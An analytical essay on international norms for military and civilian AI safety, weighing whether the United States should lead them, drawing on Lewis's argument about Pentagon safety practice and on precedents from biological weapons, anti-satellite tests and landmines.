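# International norms for military and civilian AI safety, and whether the United States should lead them

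## What international AI safety norms are and how they are made

International norms for AI safety are expectations that states share about how governments and companies should test, control and use artificial intelligence. Some cover weapons and military planning, while others cover the general-purpose models that companies sell to the public. Very few have the force of law. Diplomats have argued over autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade without producing a treaty. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reported that the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called for a treaty in August 2026.

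Some argue that the United States should lead in setting international AI safety norms, and that it can do so only if its own rules for testing, reviewing, approving and monitoring military and civilian AI systems are sound. Critics answer that rivals will ignore whatever Washington promotes, that existing law already covers the problem, or that another state could lead instead. Who is right depends partly on what counts as a norm.

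### What counts as a norm

*Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms* (Finnemore 2017) uses the standard political science definition of a norm, "a collective expectation for the proper behavior of actors with a given identity." Because the expectation must be collective, a government cannot create a norm by announcing it. Finnemore observes that American officials condemned hacking for commercial gain, but a norm began to form only when China, Britain and other G20 countries accepted the same rule.

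Norms also differ from principles in that a principle states a goal, often without saying who must act on it, while a norm sets out what particular actors are expected to do. "AI should be safe" is a principle. "Developers test a new model for dangerous abilities before they release it" would be a norm if enough governments and developers expected it of each other. Diplomats often find principles easier to agree on because they are vague, but that vagueness makes it hard to hold anyone to account later.

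A norm can still exist when governments break it. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, find evidence of norms in how governments justify their actions. For example, American officials explained at length why they had to keep landmines in South Korea, which they would not have needed to do if there were no norm against landmines.

Successful norms tend to develop in three stages. Advocates first persuade a few states to adopt the norm. Once enough have done so, others follow in a "cascade" because they want legitimacy or esteem, or are under pressure to conform. Eventually people stop debating the norm. Women's suffrage followed this pattern, with twenty states adopting it between 1848 and 1930 and about forty-eight more in the next twenty years. Finnemore and Sikkink find that the cascade rarely begins before about a third of all states have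 adopted the norm. They base this on past cases and don't offer a theory of why it happens. Many norms never get that far.

A norm also needs the support of "critical" states, those without which it cannot achieve its purpose. For AI, these include the states that build the most capable systems, above all the United States and China. But a critical state need not adopt the norm first. New Zealand, Australia and Finland gave women the vote ten to twenty years before Britain and the United States did. The suffrage case does support the idea that international norms can start as domestic ones, which is the route that advocates of American leadership have in mind.

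### The ladder of legal force

States can write a norm down in forms of increasing legal weight. The weakest form is unilateral policy, a rule that a government makes for itself, such as Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. Such a policy can impose extensive requirements within the institution that issues it, because officers and officials answer to a chain of command. It does not bind other countries, and a later administration can rewrite it without asking any other government.

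The next type is the non-binding instrument, a declaration or set of principles that several states endorse without legal obligation. The American-led Political Declaration of 2023 on military AI is an example. An American president can join such an agreement without a Senate vote, which makes it quick to adopt and presumably quick to abandon. A government that breaks its commitment faces embarrassment and awkward questions from its partners, but not legal action. Lawyers are still working out the boundary between these agreements and binding law. Fife (2026), who chairs the drafting committee of the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, presented five draft conclusions on non-binding agreements in June. The Commission's rapporteur on the subject, Mathias Forteau, whom ICLRC quotes, says such agreements may still have some legal effect.

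Technical standards influence engineers and buyers more than diplomats. A standard describes a method in enough detail that an organisation can follow it and an outsider can check that it has done so. Many standards are voluntary, and organisations have to follow them only when customers or regulators insist. According to Finnemore, for example, organisations adopted the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's cybersecurity framework partly to signal their intentions and build trust with suppliers and governments. A standard can change daily practice without a treaty, but it cannot settle a political question such as whether a machine may choose a human target.

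A treaty is the strongest kind of international norm. It is legally binding, but only on the states that join it, and they may attach reservations that exempt them from particular duties. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) ranks the ban on blinding laser weapons among the most successful treaties, because states agreed to it before anyone had fielded the weapon. That success is an uncertain guide for AI, because armed forces already use some autonomous weapons, and it is easier to give up a weapon that nobody has.

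### The law of war and the new systems

International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict, whoever started the fighting. The ICRC's *What Is International Humanitarian Law?* sets out three core principles. Distinction means that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Precaution requires constant care to spare civilians. A commander who wants to bomb an ammunition store beside a block of flats must verify that it is an ammunition store, weigh the likely civilian deaths against the military advantage, and choose the time and weapon that endanger the fewest residents. Some of this law comes from treaties and some from custom, which is general practice that states accept as law. Custom in principle binds all states. States are mainly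 responsible for carrying out this law.

The national legal review of new weapons is one of the few duties that apply in peacetime. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers reviewing an armed drone might, for example, clear it for use against ships at sea but forbid its use over towns. AI weapons are difficult to review because reviewers need to predict what the weapon will do, and developers cannot always explain why a neural network behaves as it does. A system that keeps learning may need a new review each time its functioning changes.

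The record of Article 36 suggests that legal force does not guarantee compliance. More than 170 states are party to the protocol, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites a 2019 count of fewer than twenty countries known to conduct weapons reviews. Others may conduct them in secret, but the gap is very wide. The United States never joined the protocol and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, but it reviews its weapons anyway as a matter of policy. The ICRC argues that the universal duty to "ensure respect" for humanitarian law requires even states outside the protocol to conduct reviews. Buchan agrees only in part. He interprets the duty as requiring a check before a weapon reaches the battlefield, but not the wider scrutiny during research and development that Article 36 demands.

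In 2023 the Pentagon defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). The ICRC gives the example of anti-missile defences on warships, which detect and shoot at incoming missiles by themselves. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* uses the Israeli Harpy drone, which is decades old, to show that such weapons can run on ordinary software without any AI. The Harpy circles for up to nine hours until it picks up a signal that matches its library of enemy radars, then homes in and attacks. The ICRC's definition is nearly identical to the Pentagon's, but the ICRC counts contact mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, while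 the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current text of Directive 3000.09, excludes mines.

The person who activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, when, or where. The ICRC argues that to stay within the law, that person must establish beforehand that every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. A crew can do this with a defensive gun on the open sea, but it is very hard in a city, where civilians come and go.

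A decision-support system makes recommendations to a human, who decides whether to follow them. It might, for example, combine satellite images, phone signals and social media posts into a list of suggested targets for an officer to approve. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* warns of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's output even when other information casts doubt on it. This tendency grows under stress and can lead the officer to approve targets without scrutiny, which makes the system little different from an autonomous weapon. Similar software can also spare lives, and some armed forces already use computers to estimate civilian casualties before a strike. The legal position of decision-support systems is unsettled. Rosen (2024), in *How to Make Military AI Governance More Robust*, thinks they may fall outside Article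 36 because they are not weapons, but the ICRC maintains that states must review them whenever they are part of how a weapon is used.

This disagreement bears on the claim that existing law is enough. Rosen calls the claim largely correct for military operations, since a new tool does not change a state's obligations, but sees gaps around intelligence work, decision support and uses of AI outside armed conflict. The ICRC also holds that existing law applies and already prohibits some weapons, but it wants a treaty because governments interpret that law differently for autonomous weapons. The dispute is therefore over whether governments will interpret the same rules alike without a treaty.

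Testing and evaluation means checking that a system works as intended under realistic conditions, both before and after deployment. A trial of target-recognition software, for instance, should include enemy decoys and civilians moving about. Test results go out of date quickly in war because each side changes its behaviour to surprise the other, and the battlefield may stop resembling the data that trained the software. The ICRC therefore asks developers to retest decision-support systems whenever their use or design changes, or when they perform worse than expected in the field.

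A confidence-building measure is a step that lowers the risk of misreading a rival, such as the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. Such measures suit AI because stricter promises are hard to check. A drone can look the same from outside whether or not AI is selecting its targets, so, as Rosen points out, outsiders can hardly verify that a state has kept a promise not to use AI this way. A hotline or an advance notification requires much less proof. Rosen recommends developing such measures with China and countries of the Global South.

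### Two meanings of safety

Soldiers and AI companies mean different things by "safety". In the military sense, a safe system avoids civilian harm, friendly fire and accidental escalation. A weapon that is safe in this sense still kills, but only the people its commander lawfully intended to kill. Software that speeds up planning gives an advantage over an enemy, but it is also a hazard because it leaves less time to notice a mistake before the other side responds.

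Civilian AI safety means preventing misuse and loss of control of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A person misuses a model by, for example, using it to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Developers and users lose control of a model when it acts against their intentions in ways they cannot reliably stop or correct.

Military and civilian AI safety used to concern different systems, such as a ship's missile defence and an early chatbot. Now a single frontier model can write a company's software and sort intelligence for an army. If it can find flaws in computer code, a security firm can sell that ability, a criminal can misuse it and a military cyber unit can use it as a weapon. The *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain* from Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research institute, lists this dual-use character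 among the three most pressing problems in military AI. The overlap also affects technology firms, whose infrastructure can lose its legal protection from attack if it makes an effective contribution to one side's military action, according to the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions*.

Rules written for military settings fit civilian ones badly, and vice versa. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to cyber capabilities or to systems that are not weapons, so a general-purpose model that analyses intelligence can fall outside it. A company preparing a model for the public has little reason to test how a tired targeting officer will treat the model's answers. A safeguard that stops members of the public from using a model to plan an attack may also stop soldiers from doing so.

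### Four ways to lead, and three questions

A state can lead by adopting a practice at home that others copy. The United States was the first country with a formal policy on autonomy in weapons. When the Pentagon revised that policy in 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks said the update would help keep the country the global leader in both safety and new systems (Edwards 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapon Systems Directive*).

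A country can lead by drafting the text that others sign, as American officials did with the Political Declaration. The drafter also decides what the text leaves out. A country can also lead by convening, which means bringing the parties together and keeping them at work. Canada did this for the campaign against landmines in the 1990s, over the objections of stronger states. Finnemore argues that the campaign succeeded partly because nobody suspected its organisers of pursuing a geopolitical agenda.

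Finally, a state can lead by pressure. In 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese hackers, partly to dispel the idea that state-sponsored espionage for commercial advantage was acceptable. The two countries reached an agreement on such espionage in 2015, and other G20 members adopted the same norm. This sequence does not prove that the indictments led to the agreement, but few other countries could have tried to apply this kind of pressure.

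These methods depend to different degrees on a state's own conduct. A state cannot lead by example without good practice at home, while a convener mostly needs the participants' trust. A state that applies pressure can sometimes succeed despite a poor record, though its target will be quick to point to that record. Whether the United States should lead is therefore a separate question for each method, and a reader may well answer yes for one and no for another.

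The United States can be said to lead if other governments, including critical ones, adopt the norms it promotes and change what they do. To test whether leading depends on its domestic safety procedures, we can look at cases in which American practice improved or deteriorated and see whether foreign governments responded. Even if the United States can lead, it might be the wrong choice if its norms chiefly suit its own forces or if its sponsorship drives rivals away. Rosen also reports an objection from the scholar Kenneth Payne to strict norms, whoever proposes them: AI may change the balance of power so much that the responsible course is sometimes to accept no limits beyond those the law already imposes.

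## The argument that American leadership begins with American safety practice

In late 2019 Larry Lewis, a researcher at the American non-profit CNA, argued that the United States would have to keep its own promises on AI safety before it could fully lead other countries on military AI. Lewis had advised the State Department on protecting civilians and had sat on the American delegation to the UN talks on autonomous weapons, so he was partly holding his former colleagues to their word. The reasoning of his article, *AI Safety: Charting out the High Road*, in War on the Rocks, runs roughly as follows:

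1. In its 2018 AI strategy, the Pentagon promised to lead in both military ethics and AI safety.
2. It has since done serious work on ethics but has taken few institutional steps on safety.
3. Work on ethics does not by itself make AI systems safe, because the two need different experts.
4. If the United States shows that its military AI is safe, other countries will follow its lead and allies will fight alongside its systems.
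5. Therefore the United States cannot fully lead on military AI until it takes concrete steps on safety.

Lewis means safety in the military sense. He defends the split between ethics and safety mainly in Lewis (2019), *AI Safety: An Action Plan for the Navy*, the longer report on which the article is based. His conclusion does not quite follow from his premises. He argues that safe practice would win followers, but the conclusion follows only if the United States cannot win them without it.

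### What the Pentagon promised and delivered

The Pentagon linked safety at home to influence abroad before Lewis did. Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan approved its classified AI strategy in June 2018, and the Pentagon released a summary in February 2019, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon unveils strategy for military adoption of artificial intelligence* (2019). Most of the summary is a plan to adopt AI faster, but under the heading "Leading in military ethics and AI safety", the Pentagon promised to fund research into AI that has fewer accidents and resists hacking, pioneer new ways of testing, and advocate global guidelines for military AI. It also said it would share its "aims, ethical guidelines, and safety procedures" to encourage other nations to use AI responsibly.

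Lewis concentrates on two of its promises. One was to address risks particular to AI. Some of these come with the technology itself, such as biased data, unpredictable behaviour and tampering, and the armed forces have to work on them with companies and universities. Others come from a particular military use, such as an autonomous weapon or a decision aid, and the armed forces can study those in their own experiments. In Lewis's example, a Patriot air-defence system in Iraq in 2003 misidentified an American Navy jet as a ballistic missile and recommended firing. The operator approved without checking his other information, and the missiles brought down the jet. Too little trust is also a problem. Some units in Iraq and Afghanistan kept using familiar equipment when they had better systems that they did not fully understand.

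The other promise, which American diplomats made at the UN in 2017, was to use AI to protect civilians and friendly forces. They argued that autonomous weapons could help armed forces comply with the law. The 2018 summary is vaguer than Lewis suggests. It says the department "will seek opportunities" to use AI in this way, but doesn't commit to any particular tool, budget or date.

Lewis's complaint that the Pentagon had attended to ethics and neglected safety is only partly fair, because the ethics work included safety requirements. That work came from the Defense Innovation Board, a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, which proposed in October 2019 that military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. In the board's *AI Principles*, "reliable" means that the Pentagon should define what a system is for and test its safety and security for that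 use throughout its life. "Governable" means that a person or an automatic mechanism can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The board also recommended better testing, a method for sorting uses of AI by risk, and a yearly conference on AI safety.

But the board could only advise. Lewis wanted organisational changes, and in his report he asked the Navy to put someone in charge of AI risk, run regular experiments and assess the results rigorously. The board's recommendations support him on that narrower point, since it was unlikely to recommend steps the Pentagon had already taken.

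### The evidence from civilian casualties

Lewis bases his case for protective AI on CNA's analysis of the underlying causes of civilian casualties in more than 1,000 incidents. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) explains that the method began with the study of friendly fire. Analysts reconstruct each incident from investigation reports, digital records of combat systems and press coverage, and look for causes that recur. In one incident during the invasion of Iraq, a pilot matched information about a threat to the wrong location and attacked friendly troops and civilians there.

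CNA did similar work in Afghanistan from 2009, during the fighting. Its analysts found that troops had become more careful about air strikes on compounds but still struck gatherings of people in the open, and that strikes begun in self-defence sometimes continued after the danger had passed. Commanders changed their guidance, and civilian harm fell by 20 percent within the first year. The rate of harm per operation also fell where analysts could measure it, so the improvement did not come only from less fighting. However, CNA was judging the results of its own advice, and much else changed in the war during those years.

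Lewis derived four uses for AI from the incidents. Software could watch a target area and warn of changes in the expected harm to civilians. It could also combine military and public data to reduce damage to power and water supplies, identify hospitals in images, and improve training in how to avoid civilian casualties. Lewis and Ilachinski later added a warning for analysts who mistakenly switch from following a suspect vehicle to following a different one. By 2023 CNA had analysed over 2,000 incidents and sorted their causes into twelve "pathways", according to its *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation*.

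This work is good evidence of why civilians die in military operations, but weaker evidence that AI would save them. The improvements in Afghanistan came from new orders and did not need AI. Lewis's article proposes the four uses but reports no trials of them. Protective software could also introduce its own errors. If a program that looks for red crosses and red crescents misses one, a tired crew may assume there is no hospital. Lewis and Ilachinski present that program as a backup for catching symbols that people overlook, and they report that Australian forces have found it useful in field experiments. They also observe that armed forces around the world do not seek equipment for its ability to protect civilians. Even precision weapons, which can spare civilians, were a way to hit military targets more effectively.

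### Whether existing procedures were enough

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a bipartisan body led by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the former Deputy Defense Secretary Bob Work, was more confident in the Pentagon than Lewis was. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* (2021), the commission judged that existing procedures could ensure that American AI weapons would be safe, reliable and lawful. It cited the Pentagon's legal reviews, the lawyers who advise commanders in the field, and the special approval process for autonomous weapons. It found little evidence that Russia or China had anything as rigorous. It concluded that efforts to reduce the risks of such weapons "should and must be led by the United States", partly because American policies were clear and public.

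The commission therefore agreed with Lewis that good practice at home qualifies a country to lead, but thought that the United States already qualified. They disagree less than this suggests, because Lewis also credits the Pentagon with strong general safety processes, and the commission asked for changes to testing so that the Pentagon could have justified confidence in its AI. The Defense Innovation Board had explained that such changes were necessary because existing methods do not work well for machine learning, and that adequately testing several AI systems that work together "may in fact be impossible". A sound procedure may also fail if nobody has the staff or equipment to carry it out. The commission acknowledged that any such procedures in Russia and China are secret. It therefore could not show that they were worse, although secrecy makes them hard for other countries to copy.

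Michèle Flournoy, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, argued in the *Foreign Affairs* essay *AI Is Already at War* (Flournoy 2023) that the United States could lose its military superiority to China unless the Pentagon adopted responsible AI faster. She has an interest in faster adoption, as she discloses past or present advisory roles with two of the AI companies whose products she describes. Her account of safety is nevertheless closer to Lewis's than to the commission's. She wrote that the Pentagon had yet to build the testing processes it needed to ensure that military AI was safe, and was only beginning to put its principles into practice. She also expected one serious AI failure on the battlefield to make soldiers distrust the technology and politicians suspend or ban it. On this view, a military that neglects safety may end up adopting AI more slowly.

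Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, go further in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, arguing that lower safety standards may themselves put the United States at a disadvantage against China. They start from how engineers handle nuclear power and other dangerous technologies. Society first decides how much risk it will accept. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered this kind of analysis, proposed that nuclear power should cause at most about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers then have to show that a particular system, in a particular setting, stays within such a limit. On one widely used scale, a safety function at the second of four levels may fail between once in 100 and once in 1,000 times it is needed.

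AI companies instead test their general-purpose models by measuring performance on broad sets of tasks and having testers try to provoke harmful answers. Khlaaf and Myers West object that such results cannot show how often a model will fail in a particular use, such as helping to choose targets. They compare the problem to aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design, not aircraft in general. Commercial models also give adversaries new ways to interfere with military systems, for instance by corrupting the data or software those systems depend on. The paper criticises Task Force Lima, the Pentagon's group on generative AI, for evaluating models by their general capabilities instead of using established military safety methods.

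Khlaaf and Myers West give good reasons to think that careless adoption would weaken American forces. But they do not show that China is more careful, so it is hard to say which country would be worse off. They also ask how safe is safe enough, whereas Lewis calls for more attention to safety without saying what failure rate would entitle the United States to lead.

### How practice at home could change behaviour abroad

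Even if Lewis is right about the Pentagon's shortcomings, he still needs to explain why correcting them would change how other governments behave. His article suggests that safe practice would give the United States credibility, provide a model for others to copy and earn the trust of allies.

The evidence on credibility comes from wars, not negotiations. Lewis says that investment in precise weapons and in tools for estimating civilian casualties made American operations more legitimate and gave commanders more freedom of action. In Afghanistan, by contrast, the head of US Central Command called civilian casualties a "toxic" issue that threatened American aims and strengthened support for the insurgents. CNA (2024) adds that reducing civilian harm gives adversaries less material for propaganda. These are good reasons for an army to be careful, but Lewis gives no case of a government accepting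 or rejecting an international norm because of the American safety record.

Lewis illustrates how a model might spread by imagining an American programme that uses AI to protect hospitals. He thinks other countries would want to take part, since the UN Security Council had unanimously backed the protection of medical care in 2016. That is a guess, but American principles did attract partners. The Pentagon adopted its ethical principles in February 2020, and that September it brought together representatives of thirteen countries to promote them. The National Interest's *Shared Responsibility* recounts that NATO adopted its own AI strategy, mostly about responsible use, in October 2021. This sequence suggests American influence without proving it. It also fits awkwardly with Lewis's argument, because the partners gathered around American principles while, by his account and Flournoy's, American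 safety practice was unfinished. Australia's trials of symbol recognition also suggest that a smaller country can pioneer a safety tool.

Allied trust is the most convincing of these explanations, because allies have a direct stake in whether American systems work. The United States almost always fights in coalitions, and its partners can decline to use its AI or to operate near it. If they did, American forces could lose support they need. In the Afghan province of Helmand, for example, British forces supplied aircraft and intelligence that the US Marines lacked. Lewis also warned that coalitions would become harder to run if some allies banned or restricted autonomous weapons and others did not.

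Allies differ widely in how much persuading they need. The National Interest cites 2022 polling in which public trust in AI was high in India and Turkey but low in Japan and among traditional NATO allies, which are some of America's closest military partners. The polls asked about AI in general, not American weapons, so they do not show that a better safety record would change anyone's mind. Even allies that trust the technology may be bound by different treaties and rules on the use of force. Trust among allies also does not extend to China or Russia, whose support a global norm would need. Critics often object that these rivals will not slow down, but Lewis argues that safety benefits the country that practises it, whatever others do.

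So the argument shows that safety practice helps the United States lead, but that it is necessary only for leading by example. Flournoy also suggests that countries that agree on AI norms should threaten violators with sanctions, expulsion from international bodies, prosecution and, in extreme cases, military action. Such threats depend more on power than on a good safety record, although allies would have to be willing to join.

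### What has happened since 2019

For a time the Pentagon moved in the direction Lewis wanted. In 2022 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved an action plan to reduce civilian harm and respond better when it occurs. He built on the work of three predecessors from Donald Trump's first term, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, so the effort was bipartisan. The plan covered military operations in general, not only AI. It called for deeper planning before an attack, including real-time mapping of where civilians were, as Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*.

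The second Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth did so against the advice of senior officers, according to Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*. The Pentagon's civilian protection centre still exists, but more than 30 people had to leave. One of them, Wes Bryant, who had led its assessments of civilian harm, told The Intercept (2026) that the Pentagon keeps the centre mainly to claim that it follows the law. Losing his job may have affected Bryant's view of the Pentagon's motives, but the cuts are not in doubt.

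The promise to use AI to protect civilians remains largely unfulfilled. Just Security found that the Pentagon has no programme to develop AI tools for that purpose, despite its large investment in military AI. Progress on the risks of AI itself has been uneven. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, was still urging the Pentagon in March 2025 to extend its test-safety policies to AI and autonomous systems, and to develop measurable tests of compliance with its own AI principles. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the Pentagon has since sharply cut back its testing of major weapons, which makes the commission's confidence in existing procedures harder to share.

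Rose and Allam report that American forces have killed hundreds of noncombatants since the cuts. The United States also went to war with Iran in that period, so the cuts cannot explain all of those deaths. But current and former officials told Allam that the old policies would almost certainly have reduced the toll. Zahn (2026) reports in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* that the military has also failed to account for dozens of victims from 2025. Poor records make it harder to repeat the kind of analysis Lewis based his case on.

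In September 2026 a multinational group met at NATO headquarters to discuss protecting civilians in war. The United States had helped to found the effort but sent no delegation, as Allam and Rose (2026) report in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*. It gave up a leading role soon after abandoning the matching programme at home, much as one would expect from Lewis's argument. But it stayed away by choice, and nothing suggests that its allies had stopped trusting it. The Pentagon may restore part of the programme after the backlash. If it does, the allies' response will be better evidence of how much American practice matters to them.

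## Earlier weapons norms: biological weapons, anti-satellite tests and landmines

The United States has sometimes given up a weapon, or a way of testing one, before its rivals did. These cases help test Lewis's claim that good practice at home wins followers abroad. President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and a treaty followed. In 2022 the Biden administration promised not to destroy satellites in missile tests, and most countries endorsed the idea, though China and Russia did not. By contrast, other countries agreed to ban landmines without the United States.

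### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, would dispose of its stocks and would limit its research to defences such as vaccines. A few months later he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Between 1971 and 1973 the armed forces destroyed their stocks, which included the agents of anthrax, tularemia and Q fever, as well as fungi for ruining wheat and rice crops.

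Nixon appears to have renounced weapons that the United States could easily do without. His advisers had told him that germs were poor weapons for a country with a nuclear arsenal. They act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that releases them. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who lobbied the White House, added that the United States had every reason to keep a cheap means of mass killing away from poorer countries. Jonathan Tucker, in *Biological warfare* (Issues in Science and Technology), finds it plausible that American planners feared such a "poor man's atomic bomb". Because secret field trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a huge scale, he interprets the renunciation as a deliberately misleading message that they were not worth having. He thinks criticism of American herbicide use in Vietnam probably influenced Nixon too.

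Britain had already proposed a separate ban on biological weapons in 1968. Nixon's decision made a treaty much easier to reach, but no agreement was possible until 1971, when the Soviet Union dropped its demand to deal with chemical weapons at the same time. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975.

The convention forbids states to develop, produce or keep biological agents of types or in quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. The drafters had to define the ban by purpose because making a vaccine requires the same germs and much of the same equipment as making a weapon. They did not provide for inspections. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

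Within about two years of signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that secretly developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. It employed tens of thousands of people at its height. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and although American officials suspected the truth, they could not prove it. The West learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

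The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Ken Alibek, who helped to run Biopreparat, recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind after touring the former American weapons sites in December 1991. Nixon had in fact ended the American programme, but without inspections the Soviets had no good reason to believe it. Verification would have made it harder for Moscow to cheat and shown that Washington was complying.

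Inspecting for biological weapons is difficult because a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory. In 2001, George W. Bush's administration rejected a draft agreement to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. It argued that inspectors would miss determined cheats and expose the secrets of American companies and defence researchers.

The norm had some effect. Soviet leaders hid their programme and lied about it, which by Finnemore and Sikkink's test is evidence that they recognised a norm. But they continued the programme for about twenty years, and in that time the norm affected only what they would admit about it.

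### Anti-satellite tests

A missile that hits a satellite breaks it into fragments that can damage other spacecraft. Russia destroyed a satellite this way in a November 2021 test, creating about 1,500 trackable pieces of debris and endangering the seven people on the International Space Station, two of them Russian, according to *U.N. Approves Resolution Not to Conduct Destructive ASAT Tests*. In April 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct such tests and called on other countries to make the same promise.

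The pledge covers only tests in which a "direct-ascent" missile, which flies up from Earth to its target, breaks up a satellite in orbit. CSIS's *Tracking Developments in Counterspace Weapons* explains why the text does not mention debris. All space operations create some debris, and qualifying it with a word like "harmful" would start arguments, as Russia had already claimed that the debris from its 2021 test was harmless. The pledge still allows a country to fire a missile at an empty point in space, which Russia did several times before it hit a satellite.

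The United States therefore gave up very little. It kept its missiles, and it had not destroyed a satellite with one since 2008, as the Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* points out. The Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026) argues that these tests do little for any country's military position. The United States operates more satellites than any other country, so it gains the most from keeping orbits clear. However, Congress has never put the promise into law, so a president could withdraw it.

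Canada joined the pledge in May 2022. By December eight more countries had joined: New Zealand, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Switzerland, Australia and France, according to Breaking Defense's *US call for halting kinetic anti-satellite tests gets boost from UN vote* (2022). American diplomats also took the idea to the United Nations, where the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved it in November. The General Assembly's resolution calling on states to make the pledge, *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022), passed on 7 December by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions, including India's. The resolution is not legally binding (Foye and Rosa Hernández, *UN First Committee Calls for ASAT Test Ban*, 2022). SpaceNews lists the opponents as Belarus, Bolivia, the Central African Republic, China, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua, Russia and Syria.

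By October 2023, 37 states had made the pledge, according to Secure World Foundation's *Direct-Ascent Antisatellite Missile Tests*. Only the United States, Russia, China and India have shown that they can destroy a satellite with a direct-ascent missile, and three of the four have not made the pledge. Costa Rica and Norway, which joined in 2023, had no such missiles to test. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, the norm has many adopters, as it might at the start of a cascade, but lacks most of the critical states.

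There is no public record of a destructive direct-ascent test since Russia's in 2021. This is weak evidence that the norm works, because such tests were always rare. China destroyed a satellite in 2007, the United States in 2008 and India in 2019, so there was an eleven-year gap between tests even without any pledge. If China or Russia carried out a test, others would soon know, because ground radars track the fragments. Secure World Foundation's *Global Counterspace Capabilities* (2026) counts 6,904 catalogued pieces from the four countries' tests, of which 2,773 are still in orbit.

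Competition has continued in orbital weapons, which the American pledge does not cover because it concerns only missiles launched from Earth. *China just tested a mysterious satellite-smashing weapon in Earth orbit* (Wall, 2026) reports that China tested an anti-satellite weapon in orbit in October 2026, though few details are public. The test came a month after the United States disclosed that it had orbital weapons of its own, according to *China's recent space test adds to orbital weapon drumbeat* (Lawrence, 2026).

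### Landmines

The United States was an early opponent of anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or disturbs them. Congress halted exports in 1992, and President Bill Clinton supported a treaty. But governments negotiating by consensus under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) could agree only on restrictions, which they adopted in 1996. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a full ban outside the CCW, a method that some campaigners now recommend for autonomous weapons. American negotiators wanted an exception for the Korean peninsula, and when the other governments refused, the United States did not join the treaty.

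In Ottawa, 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty on 3 and 4 December 1997, as Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts. It prohibits the use, production, storage and transfer of anti-personnel mines. Its members have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and recorded casualties fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013. The treaty does not account for all of that fall, since some wars ended and deminers cleared much land. States still hold millions of mines, according to DevelopmentAid's *UN report warns of persistent anti-personnel mine use and urges treaty adherence* (2026).

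For a long time the United States behaved much like a member of the Mine Ban Treaty. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, reports that it produced no new mines, transferred none until 2024 and used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. It also paid for more mine clearance than any other country. A norm that others had made may have influenced American practice, the reverse of what Lewis describes, but it is hard to be sure because American forces fought few battles in those years in which mines would have been much use.

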